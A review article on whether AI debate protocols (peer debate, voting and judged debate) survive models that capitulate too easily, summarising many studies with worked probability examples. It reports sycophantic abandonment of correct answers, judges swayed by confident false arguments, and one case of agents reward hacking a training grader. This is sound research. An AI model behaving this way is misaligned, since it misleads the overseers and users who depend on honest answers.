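# Can AI debate protocols survive debaters that capitulate too easily?

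## What debate protocols are and where capitulation can occur

In AI debate, language models argue over a question. In some versions, several models answer, read one another's answers and then vote. In others, two models argue for opposite conclusions and a human or machine judge picks the winner. Researchers use debate because criticism should expose wrong answers. This works only if models keep their right answers when another model criticizes them, but models sometimes abandon right answers under criticism.

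*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example. Two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, were given a school arithmetic problem that asked how many people attended a concert if an estimate of 48 was 20% too high. One copy solved 1.2x = 48 and got the correct answer, 40. The other subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. Each copy then read the other's solution. The copy with the correct answer wrote that the other had misread the percentage and was wrong, but a few lines later it multiplied 48 by 0.8 and gave 38.4 as its own answer. By the third round, both copies had rounded their answers to 38.

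The same paper also includes a case where changing an answer helped. Two copies were asked how much laundry 80 hotel rooms produce. One correctly counted 15 pieces per room, and the other miscounted 9. After they exchanged solutions, the copy that had miscounted adopted the correct total of 1,200. Willingness to revise led to both this correction and the earlier error, so an instruction never to change answers would prevent both.

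### Two families of debate

Much of the later work on peer debate follows the procedure of Du and colleagues. Several agents, typically copies of one model (a homogeneous panel), first answer the question separately. Each agent then receives the others' responses and is asked to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. The agents repeat this for a set number of rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) defines the procedure formally. In every round, an agent's response depends on the question, its own previous response and the other agents' previous responses, and the majority answer after the last round becomes the group's answer. Because no step brings in outside facts, any improvement has to come from agents recognising better reasoning when they read it.

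This kind of debate aims to produce a better answer. With three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues got 82% of arithmetic expressions right, against 67% for a single agent and 69% for a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%, respectively. They used only a hundred problems of each kind and a long-outdated model, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. They also described their agents as rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

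Judged debate serves a different end. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The game runs like this:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
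5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Debate could let a weak judge settle a question beyond its own ability. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. The judge can add, subtract and test one number for primality, but could never do the whole count. Alice states the total, and also the total for the lower half of the range. If the full count is false, at least one half must contain an error, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge tests.

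Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal players, a judge restricted to fast computations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether anything similar holds for people and real models depends on their assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left to experiments to test.

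Later versions often assign each debater a side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the prompts give each debater a different answer to a reading-comprehension question and tell it to persuade the judge that its answer is correct. In another variant, one model produces a piece of work and another criticises it. Experimenters often compare such debates with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. The comparison shows how much an opponent adds to what the judge learns from one model's argument.

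A protocol can also combine these families. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), agents revise their answers freely, as in peer debate, and a judge then chooses among the answers.

### Four places where a model can give way

In peer debate, each agent's reply is both an argument and a vote. When an agent with the right answer gives in to a wrong one, the right answer loses a vote, the wrong answer gains one, and the next round has one fewer argument for the right answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found that when three scripted peers all assert the same wrong answer, agents give in between 8% and 90% of the time, depending on the model.

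The study also examined the models' internal activations. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid". In three of the four models, agents that had switched to their peers' answer still clearly represented the original intermediate fact, although nobody had mentioned it. A unanimous vote may therefore overstate how much the agents agree.

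Not all debaters yield this easily. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss political and social opinion questions. Members ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even though friendly instructions led them to report strong agreement with one another in most of their replies. But opinion questions have no right answer to abandon, so this result may not carry over to factual ones.

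A debater can concede the position it was assigned. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice has answered "Alaska" and Bob "Bali". If Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A concession loses the game under their rules, so training on the game should discourage it. A chat model without that training still has the habits it learned as an assistant.

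Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, had a simulated user argue for wrong solutions to problems that ChatGPT had already solved correctly. They then read 30 of the mathematics dialogues in which ChatGPT failed to defend its answer. In half of them it apologised and adopted the user's answer, and in 20% it misunderstood the user's claim. In the other 30% it objected only to trivial details, such as how to round the wrong result, and missed the real error, so a debater can evidently appear to argue while leaving the main error unchallenged.

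Designers disagree on whether to allow concessions. The consultancy prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids the model to concede or abandon its assigned statement. The debaters in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also defend assigned positions, but are told to "adopt valid points" and converge on the best-supported conclusion. This is sensible when the points are valid, but a debater who is easily persuaded by an invalid point leaves the judge with both debaters arguing for the same mistake.

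A critic's capitulation is harder to see from outside. Suppose that a critic finds a bug in a program, the model that wrote the program replies that the input that triggers it will never occur, and the critic withdraws the objection. The judge then sees author and critic agree, as they would if the program were sound. In the prime-counting game, if Bob accepts a false total from Alice, the dispute never narrows to a number that the judge could test, so the error goes undetected.

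Finally, the judge may be swayed by how an argument is delivered. Yao and colleagues call a judge sycophantic when it echoes a polished or confident response despite substantive errors. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The language-model judge often chose the false answer. The order of arguments may also matter. Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates their models typically attended only to the most recent messages, and a judge with the same weakness would favour whoever spoke last.

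### When a change of mind is justified

Capitulation means dropping or weakening a position more than the opposing evidence warrants. Whether an agent's new answer is correct therefore doesn't establish whether it capitulated. An agent may reasonably give up a true answer because a normally reliable source has contradicted it, while an agent that joins any majority it meets may capitulate and still reach the right answer.

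Bayes' rule fixes how far a single piece of advice should move an agent. The agent starts from the odds it gives its own answer against the peer's. It then asks how likely the peer would be to give this advice if the agent were right, compared with how likely if the peer were right:

new odds = old odds × P(advice, if own answer is right) / P(advice, if peer's answer is right)

Suppose an agent answering a two-option question is 80% sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a peer that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the agent should drop to 63% confidence and keep its answer. Switching would be overweighting, which means changing confidence by more than the rule prescribes. If the peer were right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch.

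Additional peers count as more evidence only if they err independently. Three independent peers who are each right 70% of the time, all opposed, should bring the agent down to 24%. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes count as one peer, so they should bring the agent down only to 63%. A debater with an assigned side will argue for it whether or not it is true, so only the content of its argument should change anyone's mind.

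Capitulation is easy to confuse with conformity and sycophancy. Conformity is changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. Some conformity is warranted, since the answers of competent peers are evidence even without an explanation. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user or another agent at the expense of accuracy, and it is one of several possible causes of capitulation.

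Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these causes in a panel of five copies of GPT-4o. They took 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies had disagreed and had every copy answer again under three separate conditions: alone, with only its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning. Copies that reconsidered alone changed their answers in 37% of cases. Without that control, a researcher would have attributed many of these changes to the discussion.

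Among the cases that had been stable alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer after the copies saw only their peers' answers, which is conformity in the strict sense. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 switches came only after the copies had read their peers' reasoning. Unlike the first group, these switches introduced more errors (166) than they corrected (146).

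### Why final accuracy hides the failure

For the group, what counts is whether the majority moves. Collapse is the case in which a group whose first majority was right ends with a wrong majority, and correction is the reverse. If five agents split three to two in favour of the right answer, one capitulation is enough for a collapse; if all five start out right, it takes three. (With two agents at odds, as in the concert and laundry problems, there is no first majority, so neither term applies.)

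A change in final accuracy measures only corrections minus collapses. Across all 4,900 questions in Hao and colleagues' experiment, the first majority was right 76.22% of the time. When the copies reconsidered alone, 130 majorities turned from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy to 77.35%. Debate with full reasoning also reached 77.35%, but used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate made 107 majorities right that would have been wrong and 107 wrong that would have been right, so these changes cancelled out in the final accuracy.

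Some of these changes are noise, because GPT-4o often answers differently on identical runs. Even so, a protocol that kept the 107 gains and prevented the 107 losses would add about two percentage points. One that only made agents less likely to change their answers could prevent the gains too.

Published figures need to be compared with care because studies count different things. Yao and colleagues define "disagreement collapse" more broadly than collapse is defined above. They count every case in which the agents disagree at first, at least one of them is right, and the group fails to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tracks single agents. Its "vulnerability rate" is how often an agent that holds the right answer abandons it after reading its peers' responses. That rate was 70% for one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on a set of hard arithmetic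 problems.

Researchers draw three lessons from this. Some would have models vote without talking, so that no model can capitulate to another. Others want to keep the discussion and repair it through better instructions, training or rules about who sees what. Still others would assign debaters opposing sides and have a judge decide between them, so that a debater who capitulates loses. They disagree about how strongly models overweight opposing arguments, whether the first, last or most forceful speaker can win over a group, how often a correct minority persuades the others, and whether judges are any harder to sway than the debaters.

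## The view that models should vote rather than discuss

The simplest way to prevent capitulation is to have every model answer alone and return the most common answer. Voting also takes little compute, because each model generates a single answer without processing the others' answers. Supporters add that voting alone produces most of the accuracy that researchers have credited to debate.

### Why a vote can beat its voters

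The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of people choose between two answers by majority, that each is right with the same probability, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority does worse than a single member, and adding members lowers its accuracy further.

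Take nine voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right, and the chances of these outcomes add up as follows:

0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

As a group, nine mediocre voters are thus right about 90% of the time. The requirement is weaker when there are more than two possible answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough group will almost always pick the right answer as long as each agent gives it more often than any other single answer, even if that is well under half the time.

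The assumption that voters make independent errors is hard to meet, because copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to share misconceptions. A model might be right 90% of the time on three quarters of all questions but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contain some trap, for an average of 70%. A majority vote among nine copies would almost always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the trap questions. It would therefore be right only 75% of the time, even with a thousand copies.

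Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. On professional medicine questions, a single copy was right 78.7% of the time and a majority vote of the five was right 79.4% of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 93% of the time. On school word problems, where mistakes are more often slips that differ from copy to copy, voting raised accuracy from 87.1% to 94.0%, still below the 98% expected with independent errors.

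Shared errors are not much of an argument for discussion, however. If all nine copies hold the same misconception, none of them can supply the argument that would correct it. Discussion can only help where at least some copies disagree, and those are also the cases in which a right answer can be lost. (A vote has to be simultaneous to keep what independence it has, since a model that sees earlier votes may simply follow them.)

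### Why discussion may leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no benefit from discussion. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one answers correctly with probability 6/10. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of answer probabilities. It then draws its answer using those probabilities. With two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution, in this case Beta(6,4).

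After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every peer that gave that answer. This is the Bayesian update if the agent treats its peers' answers as draws from the same unknown probabilities that its own weights describe.

Now let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer and *A* its total weight, so that the weight on the right answer is *pA*. The agent reads *n* answers, from peers whose average belief in the right answer is *q*. On average, *nq* of those answers will be right, so

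expected new belief = (*pA* + *nq*) / (*A* + *n*)

If *q* equals *p*, which is the symmetry condition, the numerator becomes *p*(*A* + *n*) and the expected new belief is *p*, the same as before. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

For instance, an agent with a Beta(6,4) belief gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. It reads the answers of two peers who are each right with probability 0.6. Its belief rises to 0.67 if both peers are right, and falls to 0.58 if one is right and to 0.50 if neither is. On average, the peers add 1.2 to the weight of the right answer and 2 to the total weight, so the expected belief stays at 7.2/12 = 0.6.

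The symmetry condition holds for copies of one model that all read one another's answers, because they start with the same weights and add the same answers. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours' answers, because they see different answers and their beliefs diverge.

The theorem is about a single agent's belief, not the accuracy of the group's vote. In this model, discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate. If three agents start at Beta(6,4) and each counts all three first answers, including its own, their vote is right 64.8% of the time before discussion and 64.6% after one round. Because all three update on the same answers, an unlucky set pulls them in the same direction, which makes their errors less independent.

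The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents count their peers' answers and ignore their arguments. A peer with a complete proof and a peer who guessed each add 1 to the weight of their answer. Anything that gave right answers more influence than wrong ones would break the martingale in favor of the right answer. Weighting peers by confidence would do this if confidence tracked accuracy. The theorem shows that exchanging bare answers among equals is useless on average, but it doesn't cover exchanging reasons.

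### What happens when opposing answers count for more

The martingale also depends on agents weighing agreement and disagreement equally, which a model that capitulates too easily does not do. A hypothetical change to the example, not taken from Choi and colleagues' paper, shows the effect. Suppose that an agent counts a peer's answer once if it matches the answer the agent currently favours, and 2.5 times if it opposes that answer.

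The agent again starts at Beta(6,4) and reads one peer, who is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 7/11, or 0.636. If the peer is wrong, the belief falls to 6/12.5, or 0.48. The expected belief is therefore

0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.48 ≈ 0.574

Discussion now has a cost on average, even though the peer is as good as the agent.

The same overweighting helps an agent that leans the wrong way. If the agent starts at Beta(4,6) and its peer is right with probability 0.4, its expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.4 to about 0.426. Overweighting pushes beliefs towards one half, so it hurts groups that are mostly right and helps groups that are mostly wrong. A researcher who tests debate only on easy questions, or only on hard ones, will see just one of these effects.

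### Experiments in which voting did as well or better

Choi and colleagues compared a plain vote among five agents with three forms of debate, on seven sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

Qwen's gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best overall form of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, that form of debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. On larger models, voting and debate mostly scored about the same. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the vote scored 94.3% on school word problems and the best debate 94.0%. These results suggest that debate roughly tied with voting outside arithmetic, though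 a tie still favours voting, which takes less computation. The clearest exception was a panel whose members were assigned different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, it scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting.

Some of the older evidence for debate may also reflect how researchers extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues tested school word problems using the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original study, and debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. But that method marked many correct answers as wrong. When they instead told each agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

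If discussion were neutral, the average accuracy of individual agents would stay flat from round to round. It mostly did, but between the first and fifth rounds the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on word problems.

They also estimated how much such losses lower accuracy by running a debate in which any agent that produced the right answer kept it in every later round. After five rounds this version averaged 82.9%, against 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Part of its gain also comes from giving each agent more tries, but the result still shows that agents often find the right answer during a debate and then abandon it. Two practical versions that nudged agents towards the previous round's majority improved on ordinary debate, but their averages remained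 below the plain vote.

Wynn and colleagues extended the comparison to mixed panels. They formed ten panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each panel answered five random samples of 100 questions from each of three tests, first by an immediate vote and then after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, all ten panels scored 0.8 to 8 points lower after debating. Seven of the ten did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and four did worse on school word problems. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, typically about two points on each score, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten panels did worse on the common-sense questions.

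The composition of a panel mattered. Two Llamas and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test, even though the stronger model was in the majority. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. Agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers as a result, and in many cases they abandoned more.

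Hao and colleagues' experiment showed that agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone, so reading peers' responses may not cause all the damage. *The Cost of Consensus* separates the effect of reading peers from that of reconsidering, using teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. Some teams debated. In others, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a further control, agents saw their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone causes errors. The questions were difficult science and logic problems, and school word problems with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones.

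Debate was never more accurate than private revision, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. In the worst case, agents adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two peers, so showing agents fewer answers would not have prevented it. On up to 32.3% of questions, some agent had the right answer but the group returned a wrong one. Voting can fail in the same way, since a plurality vote discards any right answer that only a minority holds, whether or not the agents have talked. Two of the three models answered only 100 questions from each set, and all three are small, so the evidence against debate is strongest for large groups of cheap models.

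Voting has the further advantage, not measured by accuracy figures, that disagreement between independent answers shows users which questions to check. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) argues that a single round of debate erases this signal. It also describes auditors of debate as increasingly sceptical, citing a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues in which debate often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers.

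### The corrections that a vote gives up

The best reply to the case for voting comes from counting what is lost when models only vote. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In each debate, three copies of one model answered separately and then discussed the question for three rounds. The researchers told agents to change their answer if they found a genuine logical error in their own reasoning, and otherwise to defend it. Wynn and colleagues gave a less firm instruction in their experiments, asking agents only to use the others' reasoning as advice.

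Li and colleagues sort every debate into one of four cells, according to whether the first majority was right and whether the final majority was. For 200 questions put to GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, the result was:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| First majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
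| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy slipped only from 76.0% to 75.5%, although debate changed the outcome of 11 questions.

There were 253 collapses across all 6,925 debates. For the 6,525 debates among four small open models, Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each group had kept its first majority, which amounts to voting without discussion. Voting would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, leaving accuracy 8.5 points lower. Voting is the better choice here only if a collapse does at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction.

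Qwen3-4B alone made 461 of the 804 corrections. The other three models still made 343 corrections against 201 collapses, a gain of about three points. Llama-3.1-8B made only slightly more corrections (98) than collapses (86). But none of the four models would have done better by voting.

The instructions and the difficulty of the questions may partly explain why discussion helped here but hurt in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. In the three largest sets of debates, the first majority was right only about half the time, so there were roughly as many wrong majorities to correct as right ones to lose. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 10.2% of its right majorities and corrected 16.3% of its wrong ones. If those rates stayed fixed, debate would help whenever the first majority was right less than about 61% of the time, and hurt above that. The rates would surely change on easier questions,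 so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it shows how debate between models with the same habits can look helpful in one study and harmful in another.

Models also differ widely. Li and colleagues averaged the share of right first majorities that later collapsed within each family of models:

| Family | Models tested | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 0.3% |
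| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2% |
| Meta | 1 | 8.5% |
| Phi | 1 | 10.2% |
| Qwen | 6 | 25.1% |

The Qwen figure is misleading. Four of the six Qwen models ran with long reasoning switched on, and most of their responses stopped before stating a final answer, so the software guessed the answer from the unfinished text. When Li and colleagues reran these four models with long reasoning off, their collapse rates fell from 22–48% to 2–7%, which would lower the family average to about 4%.

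How often a model revises its answers during debate only weakly predicts these differences. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B did so at nearly the same rate, yet Llama lost correct majorities about four times as often. Sonnet's revisions were evidently right more often, and a rule that simply discouraged revision would have suppressed the good changes along with the bad. Li and colleagues found a better predictor by challenging each model's answers with counterarguments before the debate and counting how often it changed them. Model families that changed their answers more often in this test generally lost more correct majorities, although the accuracy of the first majority predicted the losses almost as well.

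Of the 253 collapses, 149 (59%) began in the first round of discussion, 47 in the second and 57 in the third. This suggests a compromise in which the group talks but returns to its initial majority answer if the first round overturns it. Li and colleagues tried that rule on a separate set of 1,255 debates, where it prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections. However, all the collapses in that set came from the four Qwen models with unfinished answers. When those models were rerun properly, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections. An early change of majority matters, but it can't be used to tell whether the group is correcting itself or collapsing.

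### Whether arguments carry more than votes

If discussion can beat a vote, there should be conditions under which it reliably does. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, set out to state them. In their model, each question has a correct interpretation and several incorrect ones. An agent reads its peers' full responses, asks how likely each response would be under each interpretation, and multiplies these likelihoods together to update its belief. The main assumptions are:

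- An agent that has the correct interpretation is more likely to answer correctly.
- No agent rules out any interpretation from the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one first response fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

Under these conditions, they prove, the outcome of the debate is more accurate than the first majority vote.

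Suppose two agents give a wrong answer, each with vague reasoning that is 3 times as likely under a wrong interpretation as under the correct one. A third agent gives the right answer with a detailed derivation that is 20 times as likely under the correct interpretation as under the wrong one. The wrong answer would win a vote two to one. An agent that started with even odds and weighed the responses properly would reach odds of 20 to 9 for the right answer. Choi and colleagues' model would count the derivation as one answer out of three.

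A good first response is not enough, though. If the derivation were only 5 times as likely under the correct interpretation, the odds would be 5 to 9, and an agent that weighed the evidence correctly would still side with the majority, which is wrong. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases, and copies of one model in a debate can do both. Most importantly, the analysis depends on agents weighing evidence correctly. Agents that overweight opposing arguments would treat the vague responses as if they were derivations.

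Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, regard the two theories as compatible. On their reading, Choi and colleagues describe what happens when equals swap information symmetrically, and Hu and colleagues describe what happens when a response carries an unusually strong signal. How often real agents change their answers because a peer's reasoning was better remains an empirical question.

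The 804 corrections do not settle this, because the agents in those debates had three extra attempts at each question as well as three rounds of reading. Li and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which debate and private revision started from the same first answers. Across 12 test settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. It also ended with fewer right answers in all eleven comparisons that used reasoning models, though four of those differences could have been due to chance. In *The Cost of Consensus*, by contrast, private revision did at least as well as debate.

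Ties explain much of the disagreement. Three agents that revise alone often end with three different answers, and Li and colleagues at first counted such ties as wrong. When they instead gave ties the expected accuracy of a random choice among the tied answers, the difference ranged from a 1.6-point advantage for debate to a 0.4-point advantage for private revision. Much of the peers' contribution was therefore to bring the agents to a single answer, which a random choice could also have done. The teams in *The Cost of Consensus* had ten members, so ties were probably rarer and agreement less useful.

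## The view that discussion can be repaired

Supporters of repairing discussion want agents to yield to a peer only when the peer is right. Making agents yield less in general would also prevent them from correcting their mistakes.

A small calculation separates real repairs from those that only make agents stubborn. Suppose that 60% of agents start with the right answer. During the discussion, 20% of these switch to a wrong answer, and 25% of the agents that started wrong switch to the right one:

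0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 lost; 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 gained

Average accuracy falls by two points. Halving both switching rates reduces the loss to one point, while halving only the rate of switching from correct to wrong answers produces a gain of four points. When discussion lowers accuracy, making agents more stubborn about both kinds of switch can at best restore the accuracy of their first answers, which they could have voted on without discussion.

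### Letting confident agents count for more

In Choi and colleagues' model, discussion is neutral on average partly because a peer's answer counts the same whether the peer is certain or guessing. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. In their version of the model, an agent rescales a peer's confidence to between 0 and 1 and adds that amount, instead of 1, to the weight of the peer's answer.

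As before, let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer and *A* its total weight. Let *W* be the total confidence of the answers it reads, and *r* the share of that confidence attached to the right answer. Then

new belief = (*pA* + *rW*) / (*A* + *W*)

The new belief is a weighted average of *p* and *r*. If the peers are as good as the agent and their confidence has nothing to do with whether they are right, discussion remains neutral. If the peers are more confident when they are right, *r* exceeds *p* on average, and the belief drifts upwards from round to round.

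For instance, an agent with a Beta(6,4) belief reads one peer, who is right with probability 0.6. The peer's confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. The agent's belief therefore rises to 6.9/10.9, or 0.633, or falls to 6/10.5, or 0.571. The expected belief is

0.6 × 0.633 + 0.4 × 0.571 ≈ 0.608

If the peer is instead more confident when it is wrong, with the two scores swapped, the expected belief falls to 0.592. Confidence-weighting then makes discussion harmful. (The published proof is a little loose, because it treats the average of a ratio as a ratio of averages. The direction of the drift is still correct in cases like this one, where every right answer carries more confidence than every wrong one.)

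Untrained models only weakly meet the condition. On hard questions, a randomly chosen right answer from Llama-3.1-8B had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 58%. Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward confidence in right answers and penalise it in wrong ones, which raised the figures to 76% and 75%. Since agents might still ignore their peers' scores, a second stage of training also rewarded them for answering correctly after reading the other agents' answers and scores.

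During this stage, some agents stopped discussing and returned only a final answer. This was reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting the grader. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". That brings back the appearance of discussion, but an agent can write "convinced" without weighing an argument.

Averaged over the six tests in the study, the results were:

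| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Agents trained for calibrated confidence beat voting by 1.2 and 2.4 points, but the voters had apparently received none of the extra training. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to pick the best answer without any reward for calibrated confidence. When they started from varied answers, these agents averaged 74.0% and 70.0%, so confidence itself added about two points for Qwen and less than one for Llama.

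Confidence scores may play no part in some corrections. In a sample exchange from the study, five agents had to name the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon. Two chose waning crescent, two chose full moon, and one chose the correct answer, third quarter, with a confidence of only 2. One agent switched from full moon to third quarter because it found the argument for third quarter stronger, although adding up the confidence scores would have favoured full moon.

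### Starting from more varied answers

A discussion is more likely to find the right answer if at least one agent starts with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different final answers as possible. The share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. Making the models' sampling more random did not have this effect; Qwen mostly gave the same answers in different words, sometimes in Chinese or Korean.

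Their proof that variety helps assumes that a group's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. This is doubtful if agents capitulate. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers are right and the other four are each wrong in a different way. A vote among the ten would choose the right answer. But the selection keeps only one copy of each answer, so the right one enters the debate with one supporter out of five, and it wins only if the other agents recognise its reasoning as better.

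Debates that started from varied answers beat the vote on most tests, but scored about two points lower on MMLU with both models. In ordinary debates, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

### Mixing temperaments

Yao and colleagues looked for the best level of agreeableness in debaters. They wrote eight instructions, ranging from one for a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first even if it has to disagree, to one for a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents even if that makes it less accurate. The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and each debate lasted five rounds.

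They first ran debates without these instructions. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with the disagreement collapse rate in brackets. This rate covers debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of those debates that did not end with every agent right or, where there was a judge, with a right verdict.

| Panel | Best single agent | Peer debate | Debate with a judge |
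|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (63%) | 71.1% (46%) |
| 2 Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62%) | 65.6% (37%) |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55%) | 72.3% (42%) |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% (32%) | 72.8% (36%) |
| 3 Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% (37%) | 66.3% (31%) |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27%) | 74.2% (37%) |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5% | 70.4% (33%) | 72.3% (51%) |

On common-sense questions, peer debate beat the best single agent in only two of the seven panels, by less than half a point, and collapse rates ranged from 43% to 86%. These rates count an agent that gave up the right answer the same as one that kept it but couldn't persuade a peer, because both prevent unanimous agreement on the right answer.

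Yao and colleagues then tried every combination of temperaments. Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly, and the best groups usually mixed firm and accommodating agents. The researchers' explanation is that a firm agent keeps the disagreement going, while an accommodating one can still be steered towards a better answer. But when a Qwen model and a Llama model debated common-sense questions, they did best when both were troublemakers.

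The gains were small. Two Qwens scored 83.6% on the common-sense questions without special instructions and 83.9% with the best combination. The mixed pair improved from 81.0% to 82.1%. The researchers picked these best combinations from 45 and 81 candidates respectively, using about 1,200 questions. With that many questions, chance typically moves a score by about a point, so the improvements may be luck.

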